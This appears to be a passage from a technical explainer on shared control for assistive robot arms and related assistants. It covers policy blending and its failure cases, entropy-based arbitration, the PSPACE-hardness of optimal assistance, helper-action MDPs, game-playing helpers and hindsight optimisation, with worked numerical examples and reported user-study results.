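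The 16% figure is rough, since it comes from eight students and one pair of arbitration functions. The researchers also used the distance-based measure of confidence, so in the "wrong" condition the robot became more confident as the student's input approached the wrong object. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of a mistaken takeover than about how often a robot with a good predictor would make one. The joystick predictor's error rate on the marshmallow recordings was far above 16%, although a robot that acted only on its most confident predictions should be wrong less often.

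The students mostly preferred whichever kind of help was faster. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, a short report on the same experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa write that all of them favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, and clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. Opinions were split on easy tasks when the robot was right. Some students preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement without noticing that it had taken over, and thought it matched their own very well. After seeing the robot make a mistake, students said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its movement whether it was right.

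The split helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. You and Hauser found that people preferred a fully autonomous mode, while Kim and colleagues found that they preferred a manual one. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that You and Hauser used a hard task on which autonomy saved a lot of time, and Kim and colleagues used easier tasks on which it saved little.

Students quickly moved against the arm when they saw it heading for the wrong object. This reduced the predictor's confidence, and the robot gave way. In the 2013 version of the work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people, including some with spinal cord injuries, adjust the arbitration function themselves through spoken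 instructions.

A single $\alpha$ may also be too crude. In *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, Bowman and Zhang argue that one weight for all six dimensions of movement gives the robot too much control over some and too little over others. They set a separate weight for each dimension, so the robot can, for instance, turn the wrist without taking over the direction of travel.

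### Averaging two safe paths

Blending can fail even when the robot knows the goal, because the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe (Trautman, 2015, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*).

Suppose a vase stands between the hand and the cup, and the hand will hit it unless it passes at least 10 cm from the vase's centre. The person steers to pass 15 cm to the left, but the robot's planner has found a slightly shorter route 15 cm to the right. The blended path passes $30\alpha - 15$ cm to the right of the centre, so the hand hits the vase for any $\alpha$ between about 0.17 and 0.83. Below that range the person gets almost no help, and above it the robot overrides a good choice. Greater confidence that the person wants the cup can therefore cause a collision, by raising $\alpha$ from zero into that range.

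A controller that replans many times a second may avoid this, because once the hand drifts left, the left route becomes shorter. But if the two sideways commands cancel, the hand never drifts and continues straight towards the vase.

Trautman proves that blending is optimal when the person's probable paths form a single group and so do the robot's good paths. If either has more than one group, blending is in general suboptimal for the combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. His alternative keeps the robot's second-best routes under consideration. It chooses the most probable combination of a path $h$ for the person and a path $f$ for the robot, according to

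$$p(h,f) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-f)^2}{2\gamma}\right) p(h)\,p(f)$$

The exponential lowers a route's score as it gets further from the person's, and a smaller $\gamma$ lowers it more. In the vase example, suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, the person is definitely going left, and $\gamma$ is 100 square centimetres. The right-hand route is 30 cm from the person's, so its score is $0.6 \times e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.007. The left-hand route matches the person's and scores 0.4, so the robot helps the person go left.

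Trautman also objects that predict-then-act counts the same data twice, because it uses the person's input to predict the goal and then uses it again in the blend. The objection is fair if the blend is meant to estimate what the person wants. It matters less if the designer keeps $U$ in the formula only to leave the person some control.

A safeguard that ignores dangerous commands is the easiest response to the safety problem, but it can override a good command. Trautman (2016) shows this in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* with a thought experiment about a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, realises the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard treats this as a collision course and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the people moving towards the lift trap it.

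*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) offers a more thorough answer by designing the robot's commands so that the blended result meets a formal safety specification. This requires a model of the person's commands at design time. A later version, *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), blends probabilities of commands. If the person's command is "up" and the robot's is "right", the robot can choose one at random instead of averaging them, which may not be possible.

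Trautman's 2015 paper reported no experiments. In a first wheelchair test, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), his method was safer than blending, particularly for novices. The results were more even in a follow-up, *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, in which Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues analysed data from ten able-bodied people who drove a simulated wheelchair through narrow corridors. With a sip-and-puff switch, which the driver operates by breath, the average number of collisions was 29.0 without help, 9.4 with blending and 5.4 with Trautman's method. With switches in the headrest, the figures were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2. Both methods significantly reduced collisions, and participants generally preferred blending when they used the headrest switches.

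Trautman's mathematical point is correct, but the trial suggests that a designer can often avoid the worst cases. In this version of blending, $\alpha$ depended on the distance to obstacles, and the planner had nearly complete control close to them, so averaging the two commands was unlikely to cause a collision.

### Help that comes too late

Javdani and colleagues also object that the robot may become confident only after the person has done the hard part. With $D$ at 40 cm and the cup 60 cm away, a robot using the distance-based measure gives no help for the first third of the way.

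Confidence based on the belief can also stay low for a long time. Suppose three cups stand close together on the left of the table, each with a 0.3 probability of being the goal, and a canteen on the right has 0.1. There is a 90% chance that the hand needs to go left, but no object is near a threshold of 0.8. The person has to steer alone until the hand is almost among the cups. By then they may have switched between several control modes to lift the hand over a pitcher and turn the wrist, even though all three cups required the same movements.

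The guidance-field system from 2026 partly deals with this by averaging the commands for all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the robot's command would point left. But the system then weights that command according to the gap in probability between the two most probable goals, which is zero here, so the robot would still give little or no help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) instead trains goal inference and arbitration together, so that the system can adjust both to improve the help.

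With a lower threshold, the robot helps sooner but also makes more of the wrong takeovers that delayed the students so much. Easy tasks took about equally long with timid and aggressive help, so there the risk brings little benefit. The objection to waiting is stronger when the early movements are laborious and several goals require the same ones. Hindsight optimisation can help in that situation, and later trials compared it directly with blending. A theorem also supports reducing help when the goal is uncertain, but it depends on assumptions examined in a later section.

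### Setting autonomy by entropy

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues set the robot's share of control without a threshold in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (October 2026). The share depends on the entropy of the robot's belief, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the goals. They built the system at Amazon to help people pick items out of a storage bin with a remote robot arm.

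The system infers the goal with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of a hidden variable that gives rise to new observations at each time step. The hidden variable is the item the person wants. The observations are the direction in which they steer, $M_t$, and where they look on the screen, $Z_t$. The system ignores rapid eye movements and uses only fixations of at least a tenth of a second. The belief in item $g$ is then

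$$b_t(g) \;\propto\; P(M_t \mid g)\,P(Z_t \mid g)\,b_{t-1}(g)$$

The system again uses Bayes' rule, but it models the two probabilities with bell curves instead of computing them from a noisily optimal user's cost-to-go. To reduce the effect of noise, it averages each new belief with the previous one, which has a weight of 0.2.

The normalised entropy of a belief over $n$ goals is

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_g b_t(g)\log b_t(g)$$

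Normalised entropy is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With six items, a belief of 0.5 in one and 0.1 in each of the others gives an entropy of 0.84. If the leading item rises to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.02, the entropy drops to 0.27.

The robot moves by model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of movements and updates the plan as new information arrives. For position, the cost of each planned step is proportional to

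$$\hat H\,\lVert p-p_h\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b_t(g)\,\lVert p-g\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the planned position of the hand, $p_h$ is the position the person has commanded, and $g$ is the position of an item. High entropy makes it costly to depart from the person's command, and low entropy makes it costly to stay away from the likely items. The planner must also respect limits on speed and height and keep a minimum distance from obstacles.

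This is closer to policy blending than it looks. When none of the limits applies, the position with the lowest cost is

$$p = \hat H\,p_h + (1-\hat H)\sum_g b_t(g)\,g$$

which is the blending formula with $\alpha = 1-\hat H$. The difference is that the robot's part aims at the average position of all the items, weighted by probability, instead of the most likely item. The obstacle limit prevents the kind of collision Trautman described, but the averaging has a similar problem of its own. If the belief is evenly split between two of the six items, $\hat H$ is only 0.39. The robot's part therefore has a weight of 0.61, and it pulls the hand towards the midpoint between the two items, where there may be nothing to grasp.

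Twenty people used a game controller and a camera view to pick three items from the tote in a set order. They tried the entropy-based system and two other model predictive controllers. One, by Jabbour and colleagues, was given the goal in advance but left the person in full control until the hand came near it. The other, by Lima and colleagues, used the distances to all the items.

| Average per item | Entropy-based | Known goal, takeover by distance | Distances to all items |
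| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Distance travelled by the hand | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |

All of these differences were significant. The most informative comparison is with the controller that was given the goal in advance. People took two and a half times as long with it, even though it could not predict the wrong item, most likely because they had to steer most of the way themselves. This is evidence that waiting can slow people down even when there is no uncertainty about the goal.

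But participants did not notice much benefit. They rated the entropy-based system and the known-goal controller about equally on control, predictability, understanding of their intentions and workload. They rated the third controller worse on most of these, partly because the items were close together and it sometimes pulled the hand towards the wrong one.

Neither of the other controllers used gaze, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of entropy. Genua and colleagues plan to test a version without gaze. They also did not compare their system with direct teleoperation or with a method that helps before the goal is clear. On average, the belief took 2.6 seconds to reach 90% for one item, more than half of the 4.4 seconds needed to pick it up. During that time, the robot's share of control grew gradually from zero, even though the hand had to go into the same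 tote whichever item the person wanted.

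## Why can the problem not be solved exactly?

An exact solution to the POMDP gives the best action for every belief, however uncertain. A designer could therefore compute it once and load it onto the robot, which would not need a confidence threshold or an arbitration function.

Small problems can be solved exactly. One example is COACH, which prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. According to Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, its designers could solve its model exactly because it has only 1,280 states. By contrast, a program that Fern and colleagues built to help people find folders on a computer has about 200 million states. Besides the difficulty of size, there is a proof that no fast method is likely to give optimal help in every case.

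### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, analyse the hidden-goal MDP as a general model of software that helps people. One of their examples is a game in which a person walks around a grid to fetch things. Every square has four doors, and the person must open one to leave. The assistant is a doorman that can open a door in advance.

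| Component | Symbol | In the doorman game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | $S$ | The person's square, and which door is open |
| Goals | $G$ | Fetching wood, food or gold |
| Person's actions | $A$ | Opening a door, walking, picking something up |
| Assistant's actions | $A'$ | Opening a door, or doing nothing |
| Transitions | $T$ | The probability of each next state |
| Reward | $R$ | −1 whenever the person has to open a door |
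| Person's policy | $\pi$ | The probability of each action, given the state and the goal |
| Starting probabilities | $I_S, I_G$ | How likely each starting square and each goal is |

The person and the assistant take turns until one of them reaches the goal or the time runs out. The assistant tries to maximise the person's expected total reward. "Do nothing" is an action like any other, so the model needs no separate rule for when to help. The assistant waits whenever it expects every kind of help to be worse than waiting. This never happens in the doorman game, because opening the wrong door carries no penalty for the person.

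The person's policy, whether good or bad, depends only on the current state and the goal, while the assistant's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. The joystick problem has nearly the same form, except that the person's push and the robot's movement take effect together.

If the goal is fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP. A hidden-goal MDP with eight goals is a set of eight MDPs that share the same states but can differ in how the person behaves and what earns a reward. Each episode takes place in one of the eight, and the assistant cannot observe which. Solving each MDP separately gives the best help for each goal, but not the best action for an assistant that might be in any of them and will learn more as the person acts.

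### Why optimal help is hard to compute

Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether any policy can earn the assistant a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, because a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all the others.

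PSPACE includes the better-known class NP, whose problems have solutions that are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. A fast method for computing optimal help would also find the 300 friends, and would prove that P equals NP. Whether they are equal was still an open question in December 2026, though Fortnow, like most computer scientists, believes they are not.

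The result holds even when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible outcome. Deterministic dynamics reduce the difficulty of POMDPs in general to that of NP, but they don't do so here because the person's policy can still be random, and the person's random choices can take the place of random outcomes.

The proof turns a quantified Boolean formula into an assistance problem. Such a formula is a claim of the form "whatever the value of $x_1$, there is a value of $x_2$ such that, whatever the value of $x_3$, …, all of these conditions hold". Each variable is either true or false, and each condition (or clause) requires at least one of several variables to have a particular value. Deciding whether such a claim is true was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

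Fern and Tadepalli make each condition a possible goal. The person secretly picks one at random, then sets the "whatever the value" variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is a value" variables. At the end the assistant earns 1 if the secret condition holds and 0 otherwise. It can be certain of the reward only if its choices make every condition hold, however the coins land. Such choices exist exactly when the formula is true, so a method for determining whether the expected reward can reach 1 could also solve the puzzle.

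Suppose, for example, there are two light switches. The person's secret goal is either "at least one switch is on" or "at least one switch is off". The person sets the first switch by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the second. If the assistant always sets its switch the opposite way, it satisfies both goals and its expected reward is 1. If it had to go first, it could not guarantee both goals. Turning its switch on would satisfy the first goal, but the second would depend on the coin, so the expected reward would be only 0.75.

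The assistant can see whether the secret condition holds, but this doesn't help it. Once the condition holds, there is nothing left to do, and until then the assistant can't tell the unmet conditions apart. With two switches, there is only one toss, and the assistant needs a response to each of the toss's two results. If the person sets 20 switches, there are about a million sequences of tosses, and each of the assistant's early choices has to suit all the sequences that could still follow.

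Real assistance is rarely like this, since a person who wants the cup does not push the joystick at random. Fern and Tadepalli call the hard cases "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. They say the problem is hard because the model does not constrain the person, who may act at random or even against the assistant. Fortnow argues similarly that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the NP problems people care about. The theorem is a good reason to give up on finding a fast method that is always optimal, but a fast method may still work well when people's actions reveal their goals.

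### Help that the person can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. For each action the person can take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door that the person would otherwise have to open. If the person then takes the matching action, the assistant has saved them some effort and earns a reward of 1. The model makes three assumptions:

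- The person can reach the goal reasonably well alone.
- The person always accepts help that suits the goal.
- Unhelpful help does no harm, because the person can ignore it at no cost.

Finding the optimal help is still PSPACE-complete in this model if the world is random. But a simple policy is provably close to optimal. It keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done. At each step it offers the help that suits the largest share of the list, with each goal weighted by its initial probability. The policy is myopic because it considers only the next offer, not what it might learn from the person's response.

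Fern and Tadepalli measure the policy's performance against that of an assistant that knows the goal and so never makes a wrong offer. The difference in reward is the policy's regret, which here is the number of offers the person rejects.

Every rejection removes at least half of the probability left on the list. If the offer suited at least half, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, so did the action that the person took instead, since the policy had chosen the offer that suited the most. Only goals that fit the person's action stay on the list. After $n$ rejections, the remaining goals had a total starting probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal is one of them, so the number of rejections cannot exceed $\log_2(1/I_G(g))$. Averaging over the goals gives

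$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\le\; \sum_g I_G(g)\,\log_2\frac{1}{I_G(g)}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the starting probabilities, measured in bits. With eight equally likely goals, it is 3 bits. One rejection leaves at most four goals, a second leaves at most two, and a third leaves one, after which the assistant makes no more mistakes. In a task of 100 steps, the person therefore accepts at least 97 offers. If one of the eight goals has probability one half and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.4 bits.

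The assistant doesn't need to know these probabilities. If it treats all goals as equally likely, the number of rejections is still at most $\log_2$ of the number of goals, so at most 7 for 226 goals. No policy could do much better in every case. Suppose the eight goals lie at the ends of a path that forks three times. At each fork, any assistant has an even chance of guessing wrong, so its expected regret is at least 1.5. Fern and Tadepalli left open whether the gap between 1.5 and 3 can be closed.

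The myopic policy is exactly optimal if each goal leaves the person only one acceptable action in every state. When a goal allows more than one acceptable action, planning can help. In a small version of the doorman game, a poor choice of first door can lead to two rejections, while the best policy never leads to more than one.

The bound depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Regret leaves out the time it takes to read and dismiss an unwanted suggestion. A person who rejects good help by mistake permanently removes the true goal from the list. A robot arm that moves towards the wrong object also, in effect, moves the person's hand, and the person has to steer it back. The result therefore applies better to autocomplete, which Fern and Tadepalli give as an example, than to an arm controlled by a joystick.

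### Doors, recipes and folders

In their experiments, Fern and colleagues used a less fragile method that also works outside helper-action MDPs. It updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, using a model of a noisily optimal user that it adjusts as it observes the person. It then calculates how good each action would be for each goal and averages over the goals, weighting each by its probability. This rule is known as QMDP or hindsight optimisation, and the next section explains it. Some versions estimated the value of an action by rollout, simulating what would happen if the assistant helped once and the person then finished alone.

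Twelve computer science graduate students played the doorman game on a grid of 49 squares. The researchers compared the students' action counts with the number a perfect player would need without help, so the results probably understate the benefit to ordinary players. The rollout version saved 55% of actions, and a version without rollout saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the person always had to open the first door.

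The assistant cut people's costs by about half even when they took roundabout routes. Some players kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible.

Fern and colleagues also tested whether planning further ahead helps, using simulated players whose behaviour they had learned from the recordings. Looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but also raised the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Even this modest gain may be an overestimate, because the planner had an exact model of the simulated players.

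The second game was set in a kitchen, where the same number of students cooked dishes from eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, and take several actions in a row. It was not allowed to pour ingredients into the bowl, because the person could not undo that. The entropy bound did not apply, because people could not ignore the assistant's actions. The assistant still saved 64% of actions with rollout and 54% without. Looking further ahead made no significant difference.

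The version without rollout tended to wait until one dish was much more probable than the rest, while the rollout version acted sooner. This is probably because the version without rollout chose actions as if the goal would be known and its help would be perfect from the next step on, so waiting appeared to do little harm. Rollout assumes no further help after the current step, so helping now is more urgent.

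The third experiment used real records of people opening and saving files. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had built a program that predicts three likely folders for each request. The file window opens in the first, and the other two are a click away. Their program made one prediction per request and chose only from folders the person had used before and the folders containing them. Fern and colleagues tested two changes on 810 requests. Their assistant revised its suggestions after every click and could suggest any of the 226 folders.

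| Average clicks per request | One prediction | Revised after each click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previously used folders only | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Together the two changes reduced the number of clicks by 10%. Most of the benefit came from the original program, since the Windows default required 2.6 clicks. The clicks came from a simulated user who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route and otherwise took the best route alone, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to suggestions that keep changing.

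### Helpers in video games

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, built a computer partner for a cooperative game in which a shepherd and a dog hunt ghosts in a maze. A person controls the shepherd, and the partner controls the dog. Only the shepherd can shoot. The ghosts usually run away when either hunter comes near, so the dog has to infer which ghost the person is after and cut off its escape.

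The number of states grows exponentially with the number of ghosts. A maze with 100 squares, two players and three ghosts has 10 billion possible arrangements. CAPIR avoids this by treating each ghost as a separate MDP, with only a million arrangements, and solving each one before the game starts. During the game, it updates the probability that the person is chasing each ghost and picks the action with the best average value. It also allows for people changing their minds, unlike a hidden-goal MDP. In one example, the person has an 80% chance of sticking with the same ghost at each step.

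Twenty graduate students played each of five levels once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert human player, without being told which was which. On the first three levels, CAPIR finished about as quickly as the expert, and participants rated it as good as or better than the expert more than half the time. On the largest level, it took only 4.3% longer. It did worse on the fourth level, where one route through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts. When players took that route, CAPIR could not tell for several turns which ghost was the target, while the expert identified it sooner.

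CAPIR infers the goal as a POMDP would, but it chooses actions without accounting for what it could learn from them. The following year, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez presented a system in *POMCoP* that plans over beliefs during the game, including how its actions will change its beliefs about the person's intentions. It can therefore take an action because the person's response will reveal the goal, or hedge by choosing one that is useful for several goals. On CAPIR's fourth level, a dog controlled this way might wait at a junction from which it could reach any of the three ghosts.

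### Why a robot arm needs something faster

Javdani and colleagues say they cannot compute the optimal action for their POMDP because the robot arm's position, its velocity commands and the person's pushes on the joystick all vary continuously, unlike the squares and moves in a maze. Their system also has to choose a new action 50 times a second. Fern and colleagues' planner needed 2.6 seconds, or 130 of these cycles, to choose one move in a problem with 245 states. Computers have become faster since 2014, but the number of possible futures grows much more quickly as a planner looks further ahead. With just nine possible pushes and nine possible robot movements in each cycle, the next five cycles, which last a tenth of a second, could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways.

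Sampling some of these futures reduces the work, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. CAPIR scales much better because it solves a separate problem for each goal in advance. The cost-to-go for the cup doesn't depend on how likely the canteen is, so a controller with one cost-to-go function per goal only has to combine them using its current belief.

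## How does hindsight optimisation choose an action?

In hindsight optimisation, the controller uses the cost-to-go functions to calculate three total costs for each action it could take next, one each for the person wanting the cup, the canteen and the block. It averages the three totals, weighted by its belief, and takes the action with the lowest average.

Suppose the belief is 0.5 for the cup, 0.3 for the canteen and 0.2 for the block, and the best policies need 100, 150 and 120 cycles to reach them. The table gives the totals for three possible actions, including the cycle the action itself takes.

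| Action | Cup | Canteen | Block | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay still | 101 | 151 | 121 | 120.0 |
| Move straight at the cup | 100 | 151.5 | 121 | 119.65 |
| Move forward, roughly towards all three | 100.2 | 150.2 | 120.2 | 119.2 |

Moving forward has the lowest average, although it is slightly worse than the best action for each of the three objects. A controller that first picked the cup as the goal would not choose it.

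The rule would be exactly right if the controller were certain to learn the goal immediately after this action. Hindsight optimisation makes that assumption in every cycle, even though the goal is still uncertain in the next one.

### Where the method came from

The name comes from work on communication networks. A network controller has to make decisions, such as which data packets to send first, without knowing what traffic will arrive next. *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization* (Chong, Givan and Chang, 2000) describes a controller that uses a statistical model of the traffic to generate many possible futures. For each future, it works out the best decisions it could make if it knew everything that would arrive. It then averages the results for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

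Chang writes in his doctoral thesis, *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*, that hindsight optimisation was inspired by Ginsberg's bridge-playing program. Because a bridge player cannot see the opponents' cards, the program deals the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards lay face up, and plays the card that does best on average. Chang compares hindsight optimisation with a form of rollout, the technique that Fern and colleagues used in their doorman and kitchen assistants. Rollout estimates what some simple policies would achieve from the current point on, so it can underestimate how well the controller could do, whereas hindsight optimisation can overestimate it.

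Yoon and colleagues brought the method to probabilistic planning in 2008, where the agent is uncertain how its own actions will turn out. In *Anticipatory On-Line Planning* (2012), Burns, Benton and colleagues applied it to goals that have not arrived yet. They simulated up to three drones on a grid of 49 squares, with randomly arriving requests to photograph strips of land. Their planner sampled 32 possible sequences of future requests and moved idle drones to where it expected to need them. In its best setting, the median run closed 52% of the gap between a greedy planner and one that knew every request in advance. In some settings, though, up to 14 runs out of 100 ended worse than the greedy planner's. In the hardest setting, the planner needed a tenth of a second for each action, which is five cycles of the robot arm's controller.

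Researchers working on POMDPs reached almost the same rule separately. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed the method now called QMDP. It solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as though the agent could see the whole state, and then averages the value of each action over the states the agent might be in. ($Q$ is the usual symbol for the value or cost of an action.)

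Hindsight optimisation and QMDP can give different answers because the imaginary planner in hindsight optimisation knows everything in advance, including the results of future chance events, while the one in QMDP learns only the present state. For the arm at the table, the difference disappears if the arm moves predictably and the robot finishes the task alone, because the only unknown is then the person's goal. The controller also doesn't need random samples, since with three objects it can calculate the cost for each and add up the three terms.

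### Exchanging the minimum and the average

The exact problem is to find one policy that does well on average over the goals. Writing $b(g)$ for the belief in goal $g$, and $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ for the cost-to-go of policy $\pi$ if the goal is $g$, the best achievable cost is

$$V(x,b) = \min_{\pi}\;\sum_g b(g)\,V_g^{\pi}(x)$$

The policy can respond to the person's pushes as they arrive, but it must be the same policy whichever object the person wants. The minimum is hard to find because the search covers every way of responding to every possible sequence of pushes.

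Hindsight optimisation exchanges the minimum and the average:

$$V^{\text{HS}}(x,b) = \sum_g b(g)\,\min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x) = \sum_g b(g)\,V_g(x)$$

Now each goal has its own policy, chosen as if that goal were known. The minimum for the cup is $V_{\text{cup}}$, which the controller already has. The value of a belief is therefore the sum of the costs-to-go for each goal, weighted by the goal's probability. In the example at the start of this section, it is $0.5 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 150 + 0.2 \times 120$, or 119 cycles.

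To choose an action, the controller needs the cost of each action for each goal, which is the immediate cost plus the cost-to-go from the state $x'$ that follows:

$$Q_g(x,u,a) = C_g(x,u,a) + V_g(x')$$

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, the conference paper that preceded their longer 2017 article, average this over the belief:

$$Q(x,b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

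The robot takes the action with the lowest $Q$. Unlike predict-then-act, hindsight optimisation never requires the controller to pick a goal, and it has no confidence threshold below which the robot stops helping.

### Why the estimate is never too high

The hindsight value $V^{\text{HS}}$ is a lower bound on the expected cost of any policy that starts without knowing the goal. If the person wants the cup, such a policy costs at least $V_{\text{cup}}$, the cost of the best policy for reaching the cup. The same is true of the canteen and the block, so the policy's average cost is at least the average of the three values, which is $V^{\text{HS}}$.

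In the example, the true expected cost is at least 119 cycles. The controller must take the same first action whichever object the person wants, so if moving forward is the best of all first actions, this bound rises to 119.2, the lowest figure in the table. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proves for POMDPs in general that the averages are always optimistic, and that averaging the values of actions, as QMDP does, is never more optimistic than averaging the values of states. (He works with rewards, so his bounds are upper bounds.) His reason is that an agent cannot do better with less information.

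The size of the error depends on how soon the person's inputs reveal the goal. Suppose the hand is on a line halfway between two equally likely goals, each a metre away. It moves at up to one metre per second, and each second costs 1 until it reaches the right goal. The hindsight value is 1. If the goal becomes clear after $t$ seconds, for any $t$ up to 1, the true cost is $1+t$. Standing still until then wastes $t$ seconds, and moving at full speed towards one goal does no better on average, because it is equally likely to shorten or lengthen the remaining distance by $t$ metres. If a firm push on the joystick reveals the goal after a fifth of a second, the true cost is 1.2, which is close to the hindsight value. If the person never pushes, the robot has to try one goal and then, if that is wrong, the other, at an average cost of 2.

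Underestimating the cost of every action by the same amount doesn't change the controller's choice, because it only compares actions with each other. In the last example, every move between the two goals has the same true cost as standing still, and hindsight optimisation also rates them equally. The ranking goes wrong when some actions would reveal the goal sooner than others, because the method ignores the value of that information.

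Hauskrecht tested QMDP on a harder problem than the joystick in this respect. A simulated robot with unreliable movements and sensors had to find a particular room in a maze of 20 rooms, and it could use a turn to check for walls. Even this small maze was too complex for the exact methods of the time. Picking the action with the best QMDP average was much faster than the alternatives he tested. But the robot did better when it used the same values to look one step further ahead and considered how its next observation would change its belief.

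Javdani and colleagues argue that shared control suits the method better, because the person keeps pushing the joystick and so supplies information whatever the robot does. They cite work on robot hands that push objects, in which QMDP did about as well as methods that plan to gather information.

### Two goals ahead of the hand

Suppose the hand is at $(0,0)$ on the table, with one goal at $(-1,4)$ and another at $(1,4)$. The goals are equally likely, and the cost-to-go is the distance to the goal. Each goal is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12, from the hand. A robot that knew which goal the person wanted would move towards it at full speed, in the direction $(-0.24, 0.97)$ for the left-hand goal or $(0.24, 0.97)$ for the right-hand goal.

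The controller averages these two. The sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add, leaving $(0, 0.97)$. The robot therefore moves straight ahead at 97% of full speed, even though neither goal is more likely than the other. A predict-then-act system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would give no help here.

As the hand gets closer, the goals lie more to the sides and more of the movement cancels.

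| Position of the hand | Forward speed with equal probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| $(0,0)$ | 97% |
| $(0,2)$ | 89% |
| $(0,3)$ | 71% |
| $(0,3.5)$ | 45% |
| $(0,4)$ | 0% |

If the belief never changes, the hand moves forward the four units that both goals require, then slows down and stops between them. Usually the person pushes to one side before then. If the push raises the probability of the right-hand goal to 0.9 while the hand is still at the start, the robot's velocity becomes $(0.19, 0.97)$. The forward part is the same as before, and the sideways part is 80% of what it would be if the robot were certain of that goal.

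### Two goals on either side

At $(0,4)$ the two goals are directly to the left and right, and no movement brings the hand closer to both. The problem is now one-dimensional. Put the goals at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line, with the hand at $x$ between them, and let $p$ be the probability of the goal at $-1$. If the cost-to-go is the distance, the expected cost is

$$p\,(x+1) + (1-p)(1-x) = 1 + (2p-1)\,x$$

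This is a straight line with slope $2p-1$, so the cost keeps falling until the robot reaches $-1$ if $p$ is more than one half, or $+1$ if $p$ is less than one half. Unless the two goals are equally likely, the robot moves towards the more likely one and, if the person does nothing, keeps going until it arrives.

If the cost-to-go is instead the square of the distance, the expected cost is

$$p\,(x+1)^2 + (1-p)(x-1)^2$$

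Its slope is $2x + 4p - 2$, which is zero at $x = 1-2p$. The robot goes there and waits.

| Probability of the goal at $-1$ | Distance: speed and destination | Squared distance: stopping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | No movement | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20% of full speed, to $-1$ | $-0.2$ |
| 0.75 | 50% of full speed, to $-1$ | $-0.5$ |
| 0.9 | 80% of full speed, to $-1$ | $-0.8$ |

The speeds are correct if the robot moves in proportion to the slope, as it does under Javdani and colleagues' controller. With only two goals, the slope is the difference between their probabilities. On this line, hindsight optimisation therefore gives the same help as policy blending that uses this difference as its measure of confidence. Javdani and colleagues note the resemblance and show that the two methods differ when a direction suits both goals.

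When both robots assign a probability of 0.6 to one goal, the first slowly carries the hand all the way there, despite a 40% chance that the person doesn't want that goal. The second moves a fifth of the way and stops. Both have the same belief and the same rule for choosing actions, but the designer gave them different cost functions. Someone watching would probably think the second robot was more cautious or less sure of itself, an impression the designer may not have intended.

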